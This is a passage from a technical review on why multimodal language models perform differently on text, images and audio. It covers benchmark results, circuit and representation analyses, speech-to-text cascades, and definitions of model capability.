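| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

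Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B evidently read the pictures well enough, because they could solve the problems from their own transcripts. InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-5.2 did no worse with pictures than with text, and GPT-5.2 did much worse with a transcript. Pixtral-12B did badly even with text, where it also gave short answers. When Sun and colleagues asked it to transcribe the picture and solve the problem in a single answer, it scored 75.9%, far above its score on plain text.

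Where the instruction appears could matter more than whether the problem is text or a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% of the problems as text. When the problem was a picture, it solved 95% if the picture also contained the instruction, but only 4% if the instruction was text.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people checked. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with pictures and 11.1% with text. Formatting errors also made up a larger share with pictures, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if models skipped the written steps in which they might have caught a mistake. But these are shares of all errors, so the number of factual and reasoning errors could still have risen.

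#### Training a model to reason about pictures

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an attempt by Sun and colleagues to fix the problem. They collected a model's own correct solutions to written questions, paired each solution with a picture of its question, and trained the model to produce the solution from the picture. They adjusted only the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, compared with 94.1% on text after the same training.

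The image encoder had therefore already been supplying what the language model needed. This favours the system view, which predicts that training on a format will shrink the gap if the content stays the same. The training also improved scores on other kinds of questions. After InternVL3-8B was trained on pictures of arithmetic problems, its score on pictures of general knowledge questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%, though its score on the text versions also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%.

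Training only the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B also raised accuracy on pictures, to 85.3%. Evidently more than one kind of change can close the gap, so the success of one fix doesn't prove that the problem it targeted was the only cause.

Short answers can't fully explain the inconsistency either. Van Sprang and colleagues asked their models to think step by step in every format and still found inconsistent answers. A model asked to reason may still write less reasoning for pictures than for text, but some models probably have other problems as well.

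#### Fonts, resolution and real documents

The size of the gap depends on how an experimenter makes the pictures. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, and that a handwriting font lowered accuracy the most. Two models still transcribed the handwriting with 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong, and their transcription errors did not predict which questions they got wrong. Most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution, but it fell quickly below that.

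Van Sprang and colleagues had found that font made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own study measured accuracy and the earlier one measured consistency. But van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy, and for most models it varied by no more than two points between fonts. The choice of fonts and the decision to leave out questions that a model had misread seem more likely to explain the difference. Colour did matter in the earlier study, where most models did better with red or yellow text than with black.

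Real documents give different results from images of text made for a test. On questions about scientific papers, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with images of the PDF pages than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the images. The researchers think developers train models on many real documents, which would make such pages more familiar than black type on a white canvas. The layout may also help. The images showed only relevant pages, so their content may not have matched the extracted text exactly. With screenshots of Wikipedia pages, one of six models improved and five got worse.

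### Facts spread over several modalities

Outside tests, a question often comes in several modalities at once. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simple logic puzzles. A puzzle might contain the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule that curious people are purple, and ask what Bob is. The rules were always text, but a fact could be written, spoken or shown as a small diagram. The researchers gave 1,000 puzzles of each kind to four open models with 5.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Each puzzle had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

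They varied how the facts in the three modalities related to each other. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Facts in text, sound and image | Mixed modalities | Everything in text |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact three times | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| Three facts, each enough for the answer | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| One useful fact and two irrelevant ones | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| Three facts, all needed for the answer | 52.0 | 94.6 |

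Adding modalities helped only when each provided a separate way to reach the answer, and even then accuracy was only slightly higher than with text. When the answer required one fact from each modality, the models did worse on average than when all three facts were in diagrams (73.2%) or speech (82.4%), so the weakest modality can't be the only cause of the drop. Scores differed widely between models, with Phi-4 at 79.1% and Baichuan-Omni at 30.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers split a chain of facts, each leading to the next, across the modalities.

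In another test, each modality supported a different answer. Baichuan-Omni chose the diagram's answer in 49% of cases, although it reasoned worse from diagrams than from any other modality. Qwen2.5-Omni most often chose the answer from the speech, and the other two models most often chose the one from the text.

The models made almost no mistakes when Wang and colleagues asked them only to identify the facts. Their accuracy on the puzzles also rose substantially when they first listed the facts and then reasoned about them in response to a separate prompt. The models could identify facts and reason about them, but they did worse when they had to do both in one step. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B could solve an arithmetic problem from its own transcript of the picture but not directly from the picture.

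The researchers also improved Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning without further training by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how evenly each token's attention is spread. Raising it in the first four layers increased accuracy, but changing it in later layers had little effect, so part of the difficulty may lie in how the early layers distribute attention among the modalities. The tests used small models and artificial puzzles, and larger models may not have the same weakness.

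### Photographs and natural sounds

A picture of a sentence contains the whole sentence, but most photographs and recordings have no exact equivalent in text. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches such material by meaning. For example, a barking dog can be presented as a photograph, a recording or the words "dog barking". Each of the 10,138 items has a question part in one modality and four possible answers in another. Every item is asked in all six pairings of text, vision and sound, which makes 60,828 questions. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of two models and of people.

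| Question part → possible answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → vision | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Sound → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → sound | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision → sound | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Sound → vision | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |

These scores are from 2025 and don't show what current models can do, so the differences between formats are more useful than the scores themselves. Replacing text with sound, with the other half of the question unchanged, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 24 points on average. Replacing text with images or video lowered it by 8. People's scores fell by about 5 points when sound replaced text.

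Both models also did better when the answers were text than when the question part was text. The researchers attribute this to training in which text is usually the output. Another possible reason is that the models have to compare four images or recordings when the answers aren't text, but only have to interpret one when the question part isn't. People had a slightly easier time with text answers too, which suggests the task itself contributes to the difference.

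The input view can explain the general order, since the words "dog barking" already state what a model has to work out from a recording. But the details fit the system view better. When models had to recognise something from its sound and choose the right words for it, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.3%, although Gemini was clearly better overall. An inherent disadvantage of sound wouldn't put the model that is weaker overall ahead.

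On questions about position and movement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% to 41% whenever sound was involved, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 82% to 93%. Many of these questions depend on differences between the left and right channels of a recording. A model that merges the two channels at the start would lose these differences before its main network could use them.

### What stronger models still get wrong

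*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a test of elementary questions about text and images, in which a model has to be right on repeated attempts and on close variants of each question. In late 2026, leading models from several developers still failed some questions that people find easy. Tests across modalities could use the same method, because asking each question several times in every format would show how much of the inconsistency between formats is due to chance.

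*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies models' errors on a test of intuitive judgements about images. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 53% were due to errors of perception, 41% to a wrong inference about something the image did not show directly, and only 5% to errors in abstract reasoning. The most common single faults were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. Failures of perception differ from the problem that Sun and colleagues fixed, where the model could read the picture and only had to reason through the question.

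These results don't decide between the input view and the system view. Images may be harder to learn from than text, or the encoder may discard a detail that the question depends on. The models' individual strengths point towards differences in training. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. Their shared weaknesses are harder to interpret. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions on all three attempts. When at least five models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. That cause may lie in the images, but the models may also have similar encoders and training data.

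## Whether a model handles text and images with the same internal parts

A model that solves a sum as text but not as a picture may use different components for the two versions, or it may use the same components less successfully on the picture. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they have looked inside the models. The convergence view predicts that, after some early processing, the same components handle every modality, while the input view predicts that different components do.

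### Five tasks as text and as images

Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits in three models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They used five tasks that each exist in two forms:

- Counting: the model receives a list of objects or a picture of them and says how many are, for example, trees.
- Arithmetic: it solves a sum such as 56 + 14, typed or drawn in black on a white background.
- Order: it names the colour of, say, the third of four objects in a row, from a description or a picture.
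- Facts: it receives the name or a photograph of a person or landmark, and gives the person's sport or instrument or the landmark's country.
- Mood: it judges whether a described or pictured scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The table shows percentage accuracy, with text first and images second.

| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Pixtral-12B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 89.3 / 73.4 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 79.3 / 70.9 |
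| Arithmetic | 99.0 / 87.5 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.2 / 67.6 |
| Order | 76.1 / 46.0 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 |
| Facts | 80.7 / 66.5 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 73.5 / 68.1 |
| Mood | 98.7 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 97.4 / 92.6 |

Text outperformed images in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but images sometimes require an extra step. The name "Dennis Rodman" identifies the athlete, whereas a model given his photograph has to recognise him first.

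### Where the circuits differ

Nikankin and colleagues divided the circuit for each model, task and form into three parts. The data part covers the positions of the picture or the text that replaces it. The question part covers the question, which was text in both forms. The answer part covers the last token, where the model produces its answer.

The text and image circuits overlapped by only 18% on average after correction for chance. To find out whether the different components also did different work, the researchers swapped parts between circuits. For example, they replaced the question part of the text circuit for sums with that of the picture circuit and measured how well the hybrid solved written sums. They compared its performance with that of the original circuit and of a circuit with random components in the same part.

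| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Effect of swapping it between modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little effect |
| Answer | 38% | Little effect |

The components that process the question in text and in images overlapped little but could replace each other, so the model seems to have several sets of components that can process the same question. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between modalities. Even the 38% overlap for the answer may not be far below what two searches on text alone would produce, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found overlaps of 39% to 80% when they repeated searches on one kind of input. This comparison is rough because they counted connections and used other models.

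The data parts also differ in function. When the researchers swapped them, they let each component work at every data position, which should have made success easier, but the hybrids still did no better than with random components. The performance gap probably starts in these parts. The system view also predicts a difference here, because all three models have a separately trained image encoder, and the main network may need different components to interpret the encoder's output. The experiment therefore can't show whether the data parts differ because of the images or because of the encoder.

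Qwen2-VL's main network started as a text-only model, while Gemma 3's was trained on both text and images from the start. Both have largely separate circuits for text and images, which makes it less likely that the separation comes only from adding images late.

### Feeding late representations back into early layers

Nikankin and colleagues also measured how similar the vectors for a picture were to those for the matching text. The similarity increased slowly from layer to layer. By the time the picture's vectors resembled the text's, the model had already moved much of the picture's information to the question and answer positions, so the researchers suspected that the picture became easy to use too late.

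They tested this with back-patching, which takes two passes through the model and leaves its weights unchanged. On the first pass, they saved the activations of the image tokens at a late layer. On the second, they replaced the same tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the saved ones and let the model continue. On sums shown as images, Gemma 3 did best when they moved activations from layer 32 to layer 5.

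Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. About a quarter of the gain came from Pixtral's judgements of mood, which improved by 17.8 points. Without them, the average gain would be under 4 points. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points.

The image tokens pass through some layers twice, so the gain might come from the extra computation. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions of the tasks, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but text accuracy was already above 97% on several tasks and had little room to rise. Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, which is better evidence against extra computation. The researchers attribute the drop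 to activations becoming less and less like those the early layers learned to process.

The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each task and kept the best, and some pairs will do well by chance. Performance on facts about people and landmarks improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and in two of the models the control did better more than half the time. Perhaps the model needs the question to help it recognise a face, in which case improving the image tokens alone isn't enough. About two thirds of the overall gap remains unexplained.

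### A shared space for meaning

The separate circuits seem to conflict with an earlier proposal by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024). In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, they suggested that a model's middle layers use similar vectors for inputs with similar meanings, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from areas that each specialise in one sense.

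Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and 1,000 sound clips with labels such as "duck quacking" in an audio model, SALMONN. In the middle layers, the representations of matching pairs were more similar than those of mismatched pairs. Because the test is relative, a photograph of a dog with a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to other captions (invented numbers) would count as support, even though both similarities are low.

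The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Oh)

Here h is the vector and O is the matrix that the model normally uses to score next words. The word with the highest probability gives a rough idea of what the vector represents at that stage. When LLaVA processed an image of a single colour, the top word out of the whole vocabulary was the name of that colour for up to about 20% of the patches in some middle layers, which is far more than chance, though still a minority.

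To check whether the models use this shared space, Wu and colleagues changed it. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and, from a certain layer on, replaced the vectors for one colour with a vector computed from the word for a third. They counted a success only if Chameleon named both the new colour and the untouched one. At the best layer, it did so in more than 80% of 48 cases. In SALMONN, they shifted the vectors for an animal's sound using the names of other animals. When they moved a mammal's sound towards a non-mammal's name, the model became less likely to say that the animal was a mammal. Because the answer was "yes" or "no" rather than the animal's name, the model had to reason from the inserted concept.

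#### Different components can write the same thing

Wu and colleagues studied vectors, while Nikankin and colleagues studied the components that produce them. Each feed-forward layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and each neuron contributes its own fixed output vector w, multiplied by its activation a:

h_new = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Suppose a written sum activates neuron 1 with a strength of 2, a pictured sum activates neuron 2 with the same strength, and the neurons' output vectors, w₁ and w₂, are equal. Both sums then add the same vector, 2w₁, to h, and its effect on later layers doesn't depend on which neuron produced it. The text and image circuits share no neurons in this example, but the result has the same meaning in both modalities. Real neurons won't match exactly, but several with similar output vectors can have nearly the same effect.

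Both studies also find that representations of pictures and text are more alike after several layers than at the start. A model can have a shared space in its middle layers and still use separate components to bring each modality into it. It can also still perform worse on pictures than on text, if a picture reaches the shared space late or with some of its details missing.

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in the evidence for the hub. Similarity between whole vectors depends mostly on features unrelated to the concept in question, such as neurons that are active for every input. They tested three audio-language models with recordings of different emotions, animals, languages and male or female voices, and with short descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry." For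 emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, whether the recording matched the description accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in similarity.

They then looked for the neurons most specific to each concept. For anger, they took each neuron's average activation for angry voices and subtracted its average for the other emotions. They did the same with the written descriptions and kept the neurons that ranked highest in both lists. They then counted how many of these neurons each recording and description had in common. Whether the two matched accounted for 25% of the variation in that count. This share was higher than with whole vectors in all 12 combinations of model and type of concept.

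Changing the shared neurons also changed how the models described audio. By shifting these neurons in a direction computed from text alone, Lin and colleagues could make Qwen2.5-Omni describe every silent recording as "happy". It did so 20% of the time without the change, and 45% of the time when they shifted the most effective of five random sets of neurons instead. Shifting the shared neurons worked significantly better than shifting random ones for 35 of 48 concepts across Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, but for only 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. That model also receives a transcript of any speech, and the words may have counteracted the change.

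These shared neurons are few. Switching off 0.2% to 0.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni damaged performance on one task before it affected unrelated ones. Their small number may explain why Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap in the data part, although they studied images and other models. They counted every component a task requires, including those that process edges or letter shapes, so a small group of neurons for concepts would hardly affect the total.

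### How a question changes the picture

Nikankin and colleagues put the data before the question in their experiment. Image tokens in these models can't receive information from later text, so the question couldn't affect how the model processed the image. The question can affect this processing if it comes first.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a text followed by an image, usually of simple coloured shapes. The text might ask, for example, how many shapes are red. They trained a probe on the tokens that covered each shape to predict whether the question referred to it. The probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, then rose to a peak in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when the text was missing, described the whole image or mentioned only shapes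 that weren't there. The information the probe used therefore came from the question and not from the shape's appearance.

The models use this mark when they answer. Song and colleagues computed the average difference between a shape's vectors when the question referred to it and when it did not. They then added this difference to the vectors of a shape that the question had not mentioned. A model asked how many green shapes there were might then count a blue cross too and answer "2" instead of "1". Such changes altered about 60% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of its correct answers in two other tasks. A mark taken from one task usually worked in another, and marks from artificial shapes also worked on photographs.

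Telling the model to focus on colour also made the vectors for each shape represent its colour more strongly, and telling it to focus on shape did the same for shape. When the researchers froze the vectors for the relevant shape partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops all further processing of those vectors, so the loss of confidence can't be due only to the features that the text would have strengthened.

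How the components process a picture therefore depends on the task. If the question were placed first, a comparison of circuits might find a different overlap in the data part, because those components would also have to respond to the text. The early layers are probably the most separate. Song and colleagues found no trace of the question there, much as Harwath and colleagues did with speech in Gemma 4 12B.

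### Whether speech models transcribe first

Engineers have long built systems in which one program transcribes speech and a language model processes the transcript. A model that accepts sound directly might learn to do the same thing internally. It would then use most of the same components for speech and text, but it would lose whatever a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice.

To test this, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared speech models with two-step systems that first transcribe the speech and then pass the text to a language model. Earlier comparisons often used different language models in the two systems, which could explain differences in their answers. For each open speech model, Billa paired the Whisper speech recogniser with the language model that the speech model contains. Ultravox, for example, has an audio encoder attached to Llama-3.1-8B,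 so Billa compared it with Whisper followed by Llama-3.1-8B.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two systems give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. With four equally common answers c is 0.25, so systems that agree on 95% of questions have a κ of 0.93. That was the value for Ultravox and its two-step counterpart when they sorted spoken news stories into four topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Agreement was lower on common-sense questions (0.78) and on whether a film review was positive (0.75). Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own counterpart, with values from 0.54 to 0.85.

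The matching mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem. In 81% of the cases where both systems chose the wrong news topic, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model they shared. Two systems with the same language model could fail on the same stories even if one never formed a transcript.

Billa therefore also looked at the internal vectors. At Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the words the logit lens produced were in the true transcript. Billa gave these words to a separate copy of Llama, which then agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (0.94) but poorly on film reviews (0.14) and common-sense questions (0.25). A few words such as "football" are enough to identify a topic, but losing a "not" can reverse a review's meaning. Ultravox must have had more information than the logit lens could recover.

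Erasing the directions that predicted the words reduced accuracy on every task to 0.3% or less in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's score on news topics much less, from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation. But on a task with two possible answers, a model that had only lost the content of the speech would still be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that it no longer gave usable answers. The erasure also applied while the model was writing its answer, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce words as well as to understand them.

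Later research supports a limited version of the idea. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that the current word can be read from the speech vectors of three models trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe. The word emerges mainly in the intermediate layers. However, *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) describes speech and text representations in current models as only weakly aligned. Both can be right because, as Lin and colleagues explain, two vectors can contain the same word and differ in most other respects. Neither result shows that the same components then process the word, and *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the extent to which speech and text share mechanisms as unexplored.

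### Emotion that a model can hear but doesn't use

If a speech model relies mainly on words, one would expect it to neglect tone of voice. The information could disappear in the encoder, or it could reach the language model and go unused. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that it usually goes unused, and describes the loss as a gap:

gap = I(Z; A) − GMI(A)

Here Z is the model's internal vectors and A is an attribute such as the speaker's emotion. I(Z; A) is the most information about A that any decoder could extract from the vectors. GMI, or generalised mutual information, is the amount the model can extract with its own fixed way of turning vectors into word probabilities. With six equally common emotions, complete information would be log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A model that always answers "neutral" extracts none of it, however clearly its vectors represent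 the emotion. Billa calls such a model a mismatched decoder because it learned to interpret vectors from text and now receives vectors from sound.

Billa proves that the loss has an upper limit, which depends on the distance between the vectors for sound or images and those for text, and on the model's sensitivity to that difference. Billa acknowledges that the limit is too loose to be useful for speech. The product of distance and sensitivity also doesn't rank the models well. It was 162 for Ultravox and 19 for Qwen2-Audio, but between the language model's input and its last layer, a probe's accuracy at identifying speakers fell by 8% in Ultravox and 39% in Qwen2-Audio.

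Billa tested Ultravox on recordings of 91 actors expressing six emotions. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified the emotion 55.7% of the time. When Billa asked Ultravox to name the emotion, it was right 17.3% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, and it answered "neutral" for most recordings.

Billa then used a method called LoRA to train Ultravox to name the emotion. Apart from a scaling factor, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices, and trains only B and A. Billa applied it to the language model's attention layers and left unchanged the encoder and the component that connects the encoder to the language model. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after this training.

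| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox's own answers about emotion | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Probe for emotion | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Probe for the speaker's identity | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Probe for the words | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Ultravox's accuracy rose by 44.5 points with training, while the probe's rose by only 7.5, leaving the model almost as accurate as the probe. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to use information the model already had. Speaker identity, which the training did not target, became no easier to read.

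The sound, the encoder and the network's design stayed the same when the emotion objective was added, so none of them can explain why Ultravox originally failed. Its earlier training had given it little reason to connect tone of voice with an answer, and the new objective rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, Sun and colleagues closed most of the gap by training on pictured questions, without changing the image encoder.

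However, Ultravox got practice with these recordings and with choosing from a list of six emotions, as well as a new objective. To separate the effects of the practice and the objective, an experimenter could train a second copy on the same recordings with a different objective, such as transcription, and test both on emotion. The existing result still counts against the simplest form of the input view, in which a model fails because the sound doesn't give it the information it needs.

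The image encoder can matter too. Billa compared two vision-language models with the same design and training recipe but different image encoders. One used SigLIP, which learned from captions, and the other used DINOv2, which learned without them. A probe's accuracy at counting objects rose by 8.2% through the language model with SigLIP and by 3.4% with DINOv2. Accuracy at judging how widely the objects were spread across the image rose by almost the same amount with both encoders (4.8% and 4.7%).

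Billa also removed the directions in which image vectors vary much more than text vectors do. In the model with DINOv2, these made up 71% of the variation, and removing them improved its prediction of text by 11.1%. Billa takes this to mean that the language model treats unfamiliar visual information as noise. But removing the same number of random directions, which made up 39% of the variation, improved prediction by 5.1%. Much of the benefit may come from reducing variation of any kind, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the training on emotion.

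## What a difference between inputs says about a model's capabilities

Suppose a model solves 56 + 14 in typed text but gets it wrong in a picture. We could say that the model can add but has trouble with pictures, or that it can add only in text. Both descriptions fit the test scores. They differ on whether the capability belongs to the model in general or only to the model when it is given text, and on whether failure in one format counts against that capability.

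### Architecture, weights or the whole system

The ability to add is better credited to a trained network than to its architecture. A transformer with random weights can't add in any format, and networks with the same architecture end up with different abilities when they are trained on different data. An architecture does affect what a network can learn and how easily, but establishing that effect takes many training runs, whereas most claims about capabilities concern one trained network.

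Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take a language model to be its architecture and learned weights. They treat the tokenizer, the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each output token as background conditions, much like the lighting during an eye test. They accept that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest counting whatever stays fixed in every test of a model as part of the model.

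The examples given for the rule are all text-only models, but it also works for images. Qwen3-VL-8B processes every image with the same encoder, so the encoder is part of the model. If the encoder loses a digit, that is therefore a failure of the model and not a case of missing input. The font, the resolution and the choice between text and picture vary from test to test, so they are background conditions.

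Experiments also need to separate the effects of the input from those of the weights. *MERIT* (2026) makes two comparisons using questions about tables. The first presents each table to the same model, with the same weights, as text, as an image or as both. The second uses a separate language model that had similar training with text versions of the tables, so a gap between the two models' results could also come from their different weights.

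### Reliable success when a model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, and they don't assume that it wants anything. An experimenter can often test whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. The answer should change if the sum changes and stay the same otherwise.

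If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the wording becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get the original sum right, but it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

Under this definition, a capable model can still fail because of a bad prompt. Success by coincidence does not count as a capability. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a man tells Ming vases from forgeries by their condition, which works only as long as the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

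The test can overstate the ability of a model whose answers change easily with a picture's appearance. Suppose an experimenter shows a model 100 sums, each in two typefaces. The model gets 30 right in both typefaces and gives wrong answers to the other 70 that change with the typeface. The typeface doesn't affect the sum, so by this test the model wasn't trying to add in those 70 cases. Excluding them leaves a perfect score of 30 out of 30. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases. A comparison of formats should therefore report how many answers the experimenter discarded.

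### Whether the model can add

On this account, a model that reliably adds typed sums can add. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, here the numbers 56 and 14, from the many inputs that can express it. The typed sum and the picture express the same query, so the model only has to succeed with one of them to count as able to add. Whether it can solve pictured sums is a separate question, which depends on whether any prompt gets it to do so.

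Sometimes a small change to the input is enough to reveal a capability. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 4% of pictured arithmetic problems when the instruction was text, and 95% when the picture contained the instruction. Its weights were the same both times, so it had the capability even though the first prompt didn't reveal it. Qwen3-VL-8B's success with its own transcripts is slightly weaker evidence, because it takes two steps. Harding and Sharadin would count a complex chain of calls to a model as a new model, though a single transcript hardly seems complex enough.

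Further training provides less direct evidence because it changes the weights, and Harding and Sharadin regard the versions before and after as two different models. But if very little training is enough to produce a capability, they consider this indirect evidence that the earlier model already had it. Ultravox fits this description fairly well, since it learned to name emotions that a probe could already read from its vectors. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that the computation required could measure how hard a capability is to bring out. As a control, an experimenter could give the same training to a model that can't do the task in text either. If that model learned to solve pictured sums just as quickly, the training would probably have created the ability in both.

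To show that a model can add only in text, an experimenter needs evidence that the digits in a picture never reach the main network in a usable form. This would be likely if a probe couldn't read them from the encoder's output and if sharper pictures and different prompts didn't help. A model may also have all the necessary parts but be unable to combine them. For example, Gideoni and colleagues' combined model usually failed to name concepts missing from its paired data, although both of its parts had learned them. Saying that such a model has the capability but can't use it means little more than that further training might work.

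One successful prompt can show that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can completely rule it out. A model's failure in one format therefore shouldn't reassure someone who worries that it could do something dangerous. For an app that adds up photographed receipts, though, only the model's performance on photographs matters. Harding and Sharadin call this kind of ability deployment-specific. In their example, a filter blocks every harmful answer, so the model keeps a general ability but lacks it as deployed.

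*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. Typed sums and pictured sums could be separate groups, so a model could have the capability for one and lack it for the other. This definition is more useful for comparing modalities because it includes the input format in the claim. Harding and Sharadin's definition better explains how a score can jump from 4% to 95% without any change in the model.

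### Scores that text alone can earn

A model can also receive credit for using an image that it ignored. The clearest example in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only model with 3 billion weights, trained on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it did better than leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used general knowledge and patterns in the questions and answer options.

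Models without this special training also answer questions about missing images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several others described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average, which Asadi and colleagues call mirages. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six common image or video tests when the researchers left out the images and videos.

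That figure exaggerates what the models get from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 20 models on 960 questions with two possible answers. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, so by Asadi and colleagues' measure it kept 61% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 50%. The share of its advantage over guessing that remained is

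(54.3 − 50) / (88.4 − 50) = 0.11

or 11%. None of the 20 models scored above 60% without the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) also reports that open models lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions when the images were missing. It is clearly possible to write questions that require an image.

Other tests vary widely. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from ten collections, with and without the images. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six of the collections.

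| Type of question | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Expert medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41 | 43 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 |
| Posters and charts (InfographicVQA) | 34 | 88 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 |

The averages are rough, partly because GPT-5.5 gave an empty answer to 79% of the questions without images, but the difference between the first and last rows is far too large to come from this. The gain on medical questions may be small because the text contains most of what a model needs, or because the models are bad at interpreting the images. The second explanation is quite plausible, since accuracy is only 43% even with the images.

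Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without its image. This left only about a quarter of the questions in three tests. The models may have answered many of the removed questions correctly by luck. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that five models guessing at random would eliminate 70% of the multiple-choice questions in their study, while the five real models eliminated 61%. The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter had kept only questions that the model got wrong without the image, and the wording of those questions may often lead the model to a wrong answer.

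#### Swapping images and questions

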